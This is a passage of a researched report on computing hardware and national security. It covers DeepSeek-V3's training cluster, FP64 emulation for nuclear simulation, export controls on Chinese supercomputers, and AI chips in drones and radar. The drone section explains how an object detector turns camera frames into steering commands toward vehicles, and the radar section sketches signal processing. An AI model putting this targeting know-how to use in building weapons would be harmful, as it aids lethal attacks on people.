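All the GPUs have to finish a step before the next can begin, so one slow or broken GPU can hold up the rest. If each GPU failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 would have a failure about every 21 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes. Zhao and colleagues also warn of errors that the hardware doesn't detect, which can spoil a model without stopping the run.

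### DeepSeek-V3's training run

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and described its training in unusual detail. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Each of these layers selects 8 of 256 experts, plus one that it always uses. As a result, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active for any token.

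The computing time depends on how many operations each training token needs and how many each GPU performs per second. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight, 37 billion active weights need 222 billion operations per token. Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion, which also has to cover attention between tokens. They measured an average of 385 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU.

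1. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is 250 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. At 385 trillion operations per second, one GPU would need 9.6 billion seconds, or 2.67 million hours (about 300 years).
3. Divided among 2,048 GPUs, this takes about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for this main stage and 2.788 million including later training. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. This widely quoted figure covers only the final training run and leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

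At 385 trillion operations per second, each GPU ran at 39 percent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in FP8, which has twice that peak, so the GPUs were running at less than 39 percent of their actual limit. For most of the run, each step took about 20 seconds and covered 63 million tokens. Gaps in the pipeline left GPUs idle for about 2 of those seconds.

The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Nvidia kept the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit speed but cut the total NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with export rules. In practice, a GPU could send about 160 gigabytes per second to the other seven in its server. Each GPU connected to other servers at 50 gigabytes per second over InfiniBand, a type of network for computing clusters.

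The experts in each layer were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the system constantly had to send tokens from one GPU to another. This took about as long as the arithmetic. If the GPUs had done one after the other, they would have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek's engineers adapted both the software and the model to the links:

- They avoided splitting matrices during training, since that needs the most traffic. They split the layers into 16 stages and spread the experts over different GPUs instead.
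- They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a GPU compute with one group of tokens while data for another is in transit.
- They restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The system sends the token once to each server over InfiniBand and then passes it on over the faster NVLink.
- They sent tokens to the experts in FP8, which halved the traffic compared with 16-bit numbers.

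These methods diverted up to 20 of the 132 multiprocessors on each GPU from the model's arithmetic to communication, and the limit of four servers restricted which experts a token could use. Even with the slower links, a skilled team trained a model that was competitive at the time. The number of chips may have limited the team more. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. At the same efficiency, the full number could have done eight times as much training in the same 54 days.

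Links matter for inference too. Zhao and colleagues calculated that moving tokens between experts over InfiniBand would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, even if the arithmetic took no extra time. With the links in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200. They had not tested this second figure, and real systems would be slower.

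### Why the cluster matters more than the chip

The NVL72 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, enough to hold all of DeepSeek-V3's weights, gradients and running averages. It draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Zhao and colleagues report that the largest companies have built clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in such racks would draw about 170 to 190 megawatts, so its owner would need an electricity supply on the scale of a power station.

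Software can make as much difference as a generation of hardware. On one network, Liu measured 12.6 gigabytes per second when GPUs exchanged data through a standard library, while DeepSeek's own library came close to the network's rated speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's in FP16 and had similar memory, yet this did little to weaken Nvidia's position. They attribute much of Nvidia's success to its CUDA programming software and the libraries developers have built on it.

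A country's capacity to train large models depends on whole clusters of connected chips, including their memory, power supply and software. A country that can design a fast processor may still lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or factories that can make enough chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies manufacturing as China's first bottleneck. It also notes that China's leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, although Chinese hardware has been catching up in computing power and data transfer.

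Running a trained model takes far less equipment than training one. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with a consumer GPU, can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. That is too slow for a company with many customers, but it may be enough for a single user who has a copy of the weights.

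## Parallel computing in nuclear and missile simulation

Nuclear weapons laboratories used parallel computers long before AI companies did. Gustafson's 1988 results came from one of these laboratories, and his test programs were ordinary physics simulations. Such programs can use thousands of processors efficiently, but they also need high-precision numbers, which newer AI chips handle less well than older ones.

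### How a simulation divides up space

To simulate heat spreading along a metal bar, a program cuts the bar into short cells and stores one temperature for each. It then moves time forward in small steps. In each step, heat passes between neighbouring cells:

new temperature = old temperature + *r* × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old temperature)

The factor *r* depends on the metal, the length of the time step and the size of the cells. Suppose that *r* is ¼, the middle one of five cells starts hot, and the metal beyond both ends stays at 20 degrees:

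| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| After step 1 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| After step 2 | 23.75 | 35 | 42.5 | 35 | 23.75 |

In step 1, for example, the middle cell goes from 80 to 80 + ¼ × (20 + 20 − 160) = 50. Each new temperature depends only on temperatures from the previous step, so five processors could update the five cells at the same time, but the steps have to run in order.

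In three dimensions, the update rule uses a cell and its six direct neighbours, so programmers call it a seven-point stencil. To use many chips, the program gives each one a block of cells. Each chip holds all the values it needs to update its block except those just across the border, so before each step, neighbouring chips send each other the outermost layer of their blocks.

A grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a billion cells. If 1,000 chips share it, each gets a block of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million cells, and sends 6 × 100 × 100 = 60,000 values per step, equal to 6 percent of its cell count. If a million chips share the same grid, each has only 1,000 cells and sends 600 values, or 60 percent. Adding chips to a problem of fixed size therefore eventually stops yielding a worthwhile speedup. The usual remedy, which Gustafson described, is to run a larger problem.

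### Why twice the detail costs 16 times the work

Simulations of moving air use the same kind of grid, with pressure, density and velocity in each cell. The simplest methods update each cell using only its own values and those of its direct neighbours, so the time step must be short enough that a pressure wave crosses no more than about one cell per step. Otherwise the calculation becomes unstable and the values grow without limit.

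A simulated cube of air one metre across contains a million one-centimetre cells. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second and crosses a cell in 29 microseconds. With one time step per crossing, one second of simulated time takes about 34,000 steps, or 34 billion cell updates. Halving the cell size to show finer detail increases the number of cells to 8 million and halves the length of each step. The same second then takes 68,000 steps and 544 billion updates, 16 times as many.

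The computation required grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so a computer 1,000 times as fast gives only about 5.6 times as much detail. Fast flows require even more computation. At five times the speed of sound, a wave carried along by the air crosses a cell about six times as quickly as it would in still air, so the time steps have to be about one-sixth as long. Missile engineers can check their calculations in wind tunnels and test flights, so they depend less on simulation than designers who cannot test at all.

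Doubling the resolution of a two-dimensional simulation multiplies the computation by 8 rather than 16, because the number of cells only quadruples. In the heat formula above, the time step has to shrink with the square of the cell size, which raises the factor to 32 in three dimensions. Programmers often avoid this by solving for all the new temperatures together as one large system of equations. This permits longer time steps, but each step then requires many rounds of communication between chips.

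### Why simulations have relied on FP64

A simulation adds small changes to large numbers many times. Suppose a cell at 300 kelvins should warm by 0.00001 degrees in every step. Near 300, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds the result back to 300. After a million steps, the cell should have warmed by 10 degrees but has not warmed at all. In FP64, neighbouring numbers near 300 are less than a trillionth apart, so the computed warming is almost exactly right. Finer grids make the problem worse because they need shorter time steps, which makes each change smaller.

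Neural networks tolerate such rounding, and training repeatedly corrects their errors, but there is usually no correct answer to check a simulation against as it runs. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026), who directs the computational science centre at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, lists fluid dynamics, climate and seismic imaging among the fields that still use FP64 to keep their calculations stable and reproducible.

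Some calculations need FP64 only part of the time. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) describes iterative refinement, in which a program solves a system of equations quickly with short numbers, calculates the remaining error in FP64, and then solves for a correction. This can be much faster than using FP64 throughout. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), which announces TOP500's twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists El Capitan, the main American nuclear weapons computer, at 1.8 exaflops in FP64 and 16.7 on a test that allows mixed precision. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) However, both tests solve dense systems of linear equations, and most simulations involve quite different calculations.

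### AI chips with less FP64

FP64 circuits take up a lot of silicon. The number of small products in a multiplication grows with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 significant bits and FP16 has 11, so an FP64 multiplication takes about 23 times as many small products (53² versus 11²). AI models hardly use FP64, so a chip company can make an AI chip faster by giving that space to shorter formats.

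Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP64 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 2.05 years in models with many FP64 units and every 3.79 years in models with few. Over ten years, those rates give increases of 29-fold and 6-fold respectively, compared with 127-fold for FP16. Among Nvidia's top models, FP64 speed, including tensor cores, peaked at about 67 trillion operations per second with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. By 2025, AMD's best GPU, the MI355X, had about 63 times the FP64 speed of Nvidia's B300.

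A seven-point stencil in a simulation performs about 0.5 operations per byte, according to Matsuoka, so by the roofline formula, memory limits its speed on most chips. The table gives that limit (half the memory bandwidth) next to the chip's peak FP64 speed, both in trillions of operations per second. The lower number is the stencil's maximum speed on that chip. The H100's peak is for its ordinary units, without the tensor cores.

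| GPU | Peak FP64 speed | Limit set by memory | Attainable speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 34 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 5 | 11.7 | 5 |

The B300 is slower than the H100 at this calculation, even though it has more than twice the memory bandwidth. The FP64 speed of Nvidia's chips has not declined steadily, however, since Rubin's ordinary units are nearly as fast in FP64 as the H100's. AMD has made an FP64 cut similar to the B300's in its own AI chip and plans a separate chip for scientific work, the MI430X, for 2027.

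*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) measured 131 calculations from 11 scientific programs and benchmarks on AMD's current GPUs, including heat conduction, fluid motion and particle transport. Memory limited the speed of most of them, which chip companies often cite as a reason to devote less of a chip to FP64. In projections for newer chips, however, arithmetic became the limit for about 50 of the 131 calculations on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. A program that barely uses the FP64 units on a current chip can still be slowed by a shortage of them if designers remove most of those units.

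### Building FP64 results from short numbers

The Ozaki scheme produces FP64 results using matrix units that only handle short numbers. Its original version works like long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator that accepts only two-digit numbers, one can split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting them into place and adding them gives 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, which is exact.

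To do this with whole matrices, the software cuts every FP64 number into slices and groups them into several matrices of short numbers. The tensor cores multiply these matrices, and the software adds up the results. Full accuracy takes seven or eight slices of eight bits, so one matrix multiplication can become as many as 64, though the software can skip those whose results are too small to matter.

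A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead. Suppose a program must multiply 6 by 8 using only their remainders after division by 7 and by 9. For 7, the remainders are 6 and 1, and their product leaves a remainder of 6. For 9, they are 6 and 8, and their product leaves 3. The answer must be 48, the only number from 0 to 62 that leaves 6 when divided by 7 and 3 when divided by 9. With 15 or 16 larger divisors, the same method recovers a full FP64 result, and it needs only one matrix multiplication per divisor on a chip with eight-bit whole-number units. Nvidia has been cutting those units too, so *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) adapts the method to FP8, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) proposes using FP4.

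Świrydowicz and colleagues tested Ozaki II on three GPUs by multiplying square matrices of different sizes. The speeds are in trillions of operations per second. Those for the GB300, which contains the same type of GPU as the B300, come from the FP8 version with 12 divisors. Those for the other two GPUs come from the eight-bit whole-number version with 16 divisors.

| GPU | Matrix size | Built-in FP64 | Emulated FP64 | Speed-up |
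|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 | 0.17 times |
| AMD MI355X | 32,768 | 66.3 | 134.4 | 2.0 times |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,024 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 0.29 times |
| Nvidia B200 | 32,768 | 36.1 | 126.6 | 3.5 times |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 4.4 times |
| Nvidia GB300 | 32,768 | 1.1 | 74.2 | 67 times |

The 67-fold speed-up mostly reflects how slow the GB300 is without emulation. Its emulated speed is still about twice the built-in speed of the B200, so emulation more than makes up for the missing units when the matrices are large. For small matrices on the other two chips, splitting and reassembling the numbers takes more time than emulation saves. Emulation with 16 divisors also raises the memory needed for two 40,960 by 40,960 matrices and their product from 37.5 gigabytes to about 120.

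In most accuracy tests, the emulated results were very close to the FP64 ones. They were also more consistent, since all three GPUs gave identical answers, which built-in FP64 does not guarantee. The method did fail in a test that multiplied the columns of one matrix by widely varying powers of two and divided the rows of the other by the same powers. This scaling should leave the product unchanged, and built-in FP64 gave the same answer as before, but the emulated results became less accurate as the range of powers widened and were eventually clearly wrong. A physics program that mixes very large and very small quantities in one matrix could have the same problem.

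The bigger limitation is that all of this applies only to matrix multiplication. Multiplying large dense matrices was not the main work in 10 of the 11 programs and benchmarks, and Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing. They all work for AMD, which has an interest in that conclusion because it hopes the MI430X's FP64 units will help sell the chip. But the stencil in the heat example supports their point, because as written it contains no matrix multiplication.

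Matsuoka argues that programmers can rewrite most such calculations as matrix operations and keep the slices on the chip, which adds little memory traffic. By his model, a B300 could then reach about 135 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second. The best result in AMD's tests on the GB300 was 88 trillion, with fewer divisors and large dense matrices. Matsuoka concedes that a three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common tool for splitting a signal or field into waves, would take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as memory alone requires, and that some calculations on matrices made up mostly of zeros run better on the few remaining FP64 units. His figures for stencils and similar work are calculated limits that have not yet been checked by measurement, so AMD's more sceptical view has better evidence for now. Nvidia has nevertheless committed to emulation. It added the method to its standard library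 in October 2025 and advertises 200 trillion emulated operations per second for Rubin.

### AI models that approximate simulations

Developers can use AI to avoid much of the FP64 work. They run a conventional simulation many times with different inputs and train a neural network to predict the outputs. The network, called a surrogate model, can then estimate the result for a new input in a fraction of a second. It runs on the low-precision matrix units that AI chips have in abundance.

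The conventional simulation still has to supply the training examples. If each run takes ten hours and the network needs 1,000 of them, the developer uses 10,000 computer hours before getting the first quick answer. This is worthwhile for someone who wants to compare 100,000 variants of a part, but not for someone who needs one very detailed result. A surrogate can also be badly wrong about inputs unlike its examples, and the error may not be apparent. Świrydowicz and colleagues mention a compromise in which a network replaces only the computationally demanding parts of a calculation and a conventional solver corrects its output.

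American weapons laboratories already combine simulation with machine learning. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) wrote in its annual report that El Capitan would run two- and three-dimensional simulations together with large machine-learning tools for looking after the nuclear stockpile. If surrogates take over more of this work, low-precision AI chips will become more useful to weapons programmes than their FP64 speed suggests.

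### What American nuclear laboratories use

El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. It runs on AMD's MI300A, which puts CPU and GPU cores in one package with shared high-bandwidth memory, so programs do not have to copy data between the two. AMD sells closely related chips for AI. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) notes that the needs of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) influenced the chip's design.

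Those laboratories mainly run multiphysics codes, which calculate several physical processes together, such as fluid motion and heat flow. Moving such a code to GPUs takes years of work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL Team Accelerates Multiphysics Simulations with El Capitan Predecessor Systems* (2024) describes how a team adapted one called MARBL. The laboratory's weapons calculations are secret, but before El Capitan went into classified service, outside researchers used it for a record-breaking simulation of airflow around rocket exhausts. The laboratory's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* quotes the claim that their method can handle problems orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.

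Los Alamos has chosen a different mix for its next weapons computer, Mission, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia are building. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes its three parts:

- Ranger has only CPUs and will run the most complex three-dimensional weapons simulations.
- Sandstone has Rubin GPUs. It will run medium-sized simulations and train AI models with more than 500 billion parameters.
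- Starlight also has Rubin GPUs, connected in racks of 72, and will mainly run finished AI models.

Los Alamos says it uses CPUs because its most complex codes access memory irregularly and contain many branches. Dale's measurements showed that these features can make a GPU lose most of its speed. The laboratory expects Ranger to be more than three times as fast as its current CPU-only machine, Crossroads, with little change to the software. For simulations of a single physical process, it expects Sandstone to be 13 times as fast as Crossroads. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) adds that the laboratory worked with Nvidia to design the CPUs, concentrating on memory bandwidth per core and irregular programs.

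Livermore runs its weapons codes on GPUs, while Los Alamos is buying CPUs for its hardest codes. Even the most experienced organisations therefore disagree about how far simulation should move to AI chips, though both want large numbers of GPUs. Los Alamos scheduled Starlight for delivery in November 2026 and the other two parts for September 2027, with classified work to begin in March 2028.

### China's supercomputers and its weapons institute

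In 2015 the United States restricted four Chinese organisations over suspected nuclear work: the National University of Defense Technology and supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the university had used American processors and coprocessors to build TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, the supercomputers suspected of being used for this work. The notice cites "specific and articulated facts" as the legal standard for a listing but does not state those facts.

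The U.S. Department of Commerce added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List in 2021, including the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. In the announcement, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputers vital for "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" and named nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples.

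The Shenzhen centre's LineShine supercomputer took first place in the TOP500 ranking from El Capitan in June 2026, with 2.198 exaflops in FP64, and kept it in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). It contains no GPUs or other accelerators. Weng (翁, 2026) explains in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, that export controls had cut the centre off from American GPUs.

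LineShine's processors are CPUs built for parallel arithmetic. Each has 304 cores, and the machine's theoretical peak works out to 128 FP64 operations per core per clock cycle. TOP500 lists its energy efficiency at 52 billion operations per second per watt, only about 15 percent below El Capitan's 61. LineShine beats El Capitan on a benchmark with irregular memory access, which resembles real simulations more closely than the main benchmark does, although both machines reach only about 1 percent of their main score on it. El Capitan is about twice as fast when short numbers are allowed.

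A country without American AI chips can therefore build a world-class computer for FP64 simulation. Controls on those chips probably hinder China more in AI than in conventional weapons simulation. No public evidence shows that LineShine is used for weapons work, but it has the kind of speed such work needs.

Better evidence of actual use comes from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons institute, which has been on an American export blacklist since 1997. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* reports that the Wall Street Journal reviewed the academy's procurement documents and research papers and found that it had obtained chips from American companies such as Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times since 2020, through resellers in China. At least 34 of its papers over a decade mentioned American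 chips, and nuclear experts linked at least seven of those papers to maintaining nuclear stockpiles.

*Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites these purchases as a reason for the 2022 export controls. It argues that the parallel design that makes GPUs good at AI also helps in simulating hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. That is true of grid calculations in general, but the purchases are weaker evidence about AI chips because of the hardware involved. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* identifies Intel Xeon Gold server CPUs and Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics cards, which are all sold openly, the graphics cards mostly to gamers. Nvidia's desktop graphics chips have very few FP64 units. One from 2020 has 2 per multiprocessor, while the data-centre chip of the same generation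 has 32. The findings show that the academy wanted American chips and could get ordinary ones despite a blacklist, but not that its weapons simulations depended on advanced AI chips.

### How much computing power a weapon needs

The main objection to treating computing power as decisive is historical. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952, when the best computers performed thousands of operations per second, compared with billions on a phone today. If that was enough to design such a weapon, a country that cannot buy the latest chips almost certainly has enough computing power to do the same.

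American officials faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when they had to choose a speed above which computers would need an export licence. They measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, examined which computers American security programmes used. According to GAO (1998), the auditing office of the US Congress, the study found that many of the applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS (roughly 7 billion operations per second), or at 10,000 and above. The study also concluded that controlling machines below 7,000 would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective. The Intel CPU in Google's 2017 comparison reached 1.3 trillion operations per second, and any electronics shop now sells the computing power that American weapons scientists used in the 1990s.

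GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had named nuclear weapons, code-breaking, conventional weapons and military operations as uses for fast computers. The government had worked out how particular countries might use these computers, and how much speed they would need, only for nuclear weapons.

The work has changed since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, which answers the historical objection. American warheads have been ageing since then, and engineers have to judge whether an old material still behaves as it should, or whether a replacement part will work, without setting off the weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American programme, says the Mission supercomputer will let scientists assess and modernise the arsenal without nuclear tests. Los Alamos expects it to cut the time for the largest studies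 from months to days. Engineers do much of this work by simulation, but they also still test parts and mock weapons in the laboratory.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different countries. The early history suggests that a state building its first weapons needs little computing power by today's standards. A state with an established arsenal needs far more if it wants to change its designs without testing them, and it can check its simulations against data from its old tests. China, which announced a halt to testing in 1996, is in this second group. Faster computers would help it study more design variants in more detail, but finer detail requires so much more computation that doubling the computing power improves the resolution of a three-dimensional simulation by only about 19 percent.

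A second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), set out three conditions for controls on fast computers to work. There must be important security problems that cannot be solved well without such machines, rival countries must have the skill and means to work on those problems, and the machines must have features that make control practical. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found many military applications but had increasing difficulty finding any that clearly met all three conditions. They concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

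Nuclear simulation in China meets the first two conditions reasonably well, because maintaining and changing warheads without tests takes very large computers, and China has both the weapons and the scientists. Export control is now the weak point, since the Shenzhen centre built LineShine five years after the United States blacklisted the centre.

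## AI chips on board weapons and in targeting systems

A drone has to carry its computer and the battery that runs it, whereas a weapons laboratory can house its computers in a large hall with its own power supply. The drone's computer also has to react within a fraction of a second. But recognising a vehicle in a picture takes far less arithmetic than simulating a warhead, and a module smaller than a credit card can do it.

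### From camera frame to steering command

Such a drone runs an object detector, a neural network that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. The same method is used to count fruit, monitor traffic and attack vehicles, and most published measurements come from civilian uses. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested several detectors from the widely used YOLO family on drone images. The smallest, YOLO11n, has 2.6 million weights and needs 6.3 billion operations per frame.

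A frame goes through these steps:

1. The software shrinks the frame to 640 by 640 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes about 1.2 million numbers.
2. The first layers pick out simple patterns such as edges.
3. Later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as wheels and windscreens.
4. The last layer produces a list of possible objects, each with the coordinates of a box, a type (such as "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards those with low scores.
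5. The software matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames, so that it can follow one object over time. If the chosen box is to the right of the centre of the picture, it sends the flight controller a command to turn right.

The layers in steps 2 and 3 mostly use convolution, which multiplies a small patch of the picture by a small grid of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 on three pixels of equal brightness (10, 10, 10) and 190 at an edge (10, 10, 200). A typical first layer has 16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and applies them at 320 by 320 positions. That makes 1.6 million outputs, each a sum of 27 products, and no output depends on another. If the patches form the rows of one matrix and the filters form the columns of another, the layer is a matrix multiplication with 88 million operations.

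Step 5 takes very few operations and uses the results of earlier frames, so it suits a CPU. Embedded AI modules therefore contain both kinds of processor. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano combines a six-core CPU with a 1,024-core GPU and draws 7 to 15 watts, according to *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026).

Some designs replace the steering rule with another network. *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs* (2026) timed networks that calculate how far a small disaster-response drone should turn. One pass took about 1.5 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin and 45 to 112 milliseconds on a small CPU.

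### Why a small chip is enough

A Jetson Orin NX, a more powerful module, ran YOLO11n at 43.7 frames per second with a power limit of 10 watts. That speed requires about 275 billion operations per second. An H100's 16-bit peak is 3,600 times as high, and a B300 draws 110 times the module's power limit, so a small drone would not need a data-centre GPU and could not carry one.

A CPU can run the same network, but slowly. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (Ranjan, Kothawade et al., 2026), a study of detecting dead fish in a farm tank, measured the speed on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer without an AI accelerator. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) ran a larger detector, which also outlines each object, on a Jetson Orin Nano and on the older Raspberry Pi 4. The last column below shows how far a drone flying at 30 kilometres per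 hour travels while its computer processes one frame.

| Network and board | Processor | Time per frame | Energy per frame | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n, Jetson Orin NX (10 W) | GPU | 23 ms | 0.23 J | 0.2 m |
| YOLO11n, Raspberry Pi 5 | CPU | 149 ms | – | 1.2 m |
| YOLO11m, Jetson Orin NX (40 W) | GPU | 34 ms | 1.4 J | 0.3 m |
| YOLO11m, Raspberry Pi 5 | CPU | 960 ms | – | 8 m |
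| YOLO26 with outlines, Jetson Orin Nano | GPU | 70 ms | about 0.7 J | 0.6 m |
| YOLO26 with outlines, Raspberry Pi 4 | CPU | 1,960 ms | about 11 J | 16 m |

The Raspberry Pi 4 drew only about half as much power as the Jetson but took 28 times as long, so it used roughly 16 times as much energy per frame. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) cites 20 frames per second as the usual minimum for drones flying below 30 kilometres per hour. A drone would need 39 Raspberry Pi 4s and about 220 watts to reach that rate with the network in the last row. Three Raspberry Pi 5s could manage 20 frames per second with YOLO11n if each processed every third frame, but each frame would still take 149 milliseconds, so the drone would react no sooner. Without a fan, the Pi 5 overheated within minutes and slowed down.

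These comparisons favour the GPU somewhat, because the CPUs are cheap and the Jetsons mostly used numbers with fewer bits. The advantage also depends on the task. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) found that, when running language models, a Jetson's GPU was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as energy-efficient as the CPU on the same module. Generating text one token at a time depends heavily on memory, which the two processors share.

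Shorter numbers save energy on small chips too, but converting a network to them can stop it from working. *CucumberVision at the Edge* describes a detector that ran 2.4 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi after conversion to eight-bit numbers, but found no objects in any picture. The network's output held coordinates of up to 640 and confidence scores of up to 1. The conversion put both on a single scale with steps of 7.71, so a score of 0.85 was rounded to zero. Keeping the final part of the network in 32-bit numbers fixed the problem but reduced the speedup to 1.4 times.

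A chip that keeps up with the camera may still run an inaccurate network. On the drone pictures, YOLO11m scored 83 out of 100 for cars but only 20 for bicycles, on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) ran detection, tracking and counting together on a Jetson at a steady 30 frames per second, but their fruit counts were off by 6 to 52 percent. The results were more stable when the camera faced the row of trees from the side.

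### Radar and radio signals

Radar processing also consists mostly of independent sums of products. A radar sends a pulse with a known pattern and measures how long the echo takes to return. Suppose the pattern is 1, 1, −1 and the receiver, which takes one sample per microsecond, records 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, 0. The processor lines the pattern up with the samples at each possible delay, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds the products. For delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 microseconds, the sums are −1, 0, 3 and 0. The largest sum marks the echo, which therefore took two microseconds to return. Radio waves travel about 300 metres per microsecond, so they covered 600 metres there and back, and the object is 300 metres away. A real radar tests many more delays for every pulse, and it can test them all at once.

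In signals intelligence, a receiver records a wide band of radio frequencies and software searches it for transmissions. The software separates the frequencies with the fast Fourier transform (FFT). Calculating 4,096 frequencies directly from 4,096 samples would take 16.8 million multiply-accumulates. The FFT reuses intermediate results and needs only 12 rounds of 2,048 small calculations, and all the calculations within a round can run in parallel.

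In electronic warfare, this analysis has to be fast, because a jammer must respond while the other side's radar is still transmitting. FPGAs, the chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, suit this work because an engineer can give each step of the calculation its own circuit. Samples then flow straight through, and every result appears after the same number of clock cycles. A GPU reaches high throughput by switching among thousands of threads, which makes individual delays longer and less predictable. *Digital Signal Processing for Beam Instrumentation* (2026), a guide for particle accelerator engineers, recommends FPGAs for highly parallel work that needs short, predictable delays.

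FPGAs can also be more efficient for small transforms. *Soft GPGPU versus IP cores* (Langhammer, 2024) found that a programmable processor built on an FPGA was more efficient than Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, at FFTs of 256 to 4,096 points. Langhammer worked for Intel, which sold FPGAs. GPUs suit radar tasks that involve more data and are less urgent. *Efficient FFT mapping on GPU for radar processing application* (2015) used them for synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into one detailed image.

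All this is research, but fielded jammers use the same mathematics. The signal processing needs parallel hardware but not necessarily AI chips. What BIS called "cognitive electronic warfare" adds neural networks, for example to classify unfamiliar signals, and AI chips can help run them.

### AI modules in Russian drones and missiles

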